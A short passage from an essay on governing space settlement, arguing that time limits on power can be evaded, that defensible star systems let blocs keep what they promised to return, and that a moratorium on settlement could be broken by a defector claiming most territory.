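An expiry date can also be deceptive. A government with emergency powers for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and then another forty, without formally abolishing the limit. The date limits power only if other people can still enforce it when it arrives. This is a particular problem in space because, if star systems are easy to defend, a bloc that has promised to return its share after twenty years can keep it.

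The blocs might do better to postpone space settlement itself. Waiting twenty years would reduce the number of galaxies they could reach by one part in 250 million. But a ban on settlement would have to cover everyone. MacAskill estimates in his Forethought essay that the energy the Sun produces in minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. A group that broke the ban could claim most of the territory the others were waiting to discuss, and if defence was easy enough, the others could not take it back.
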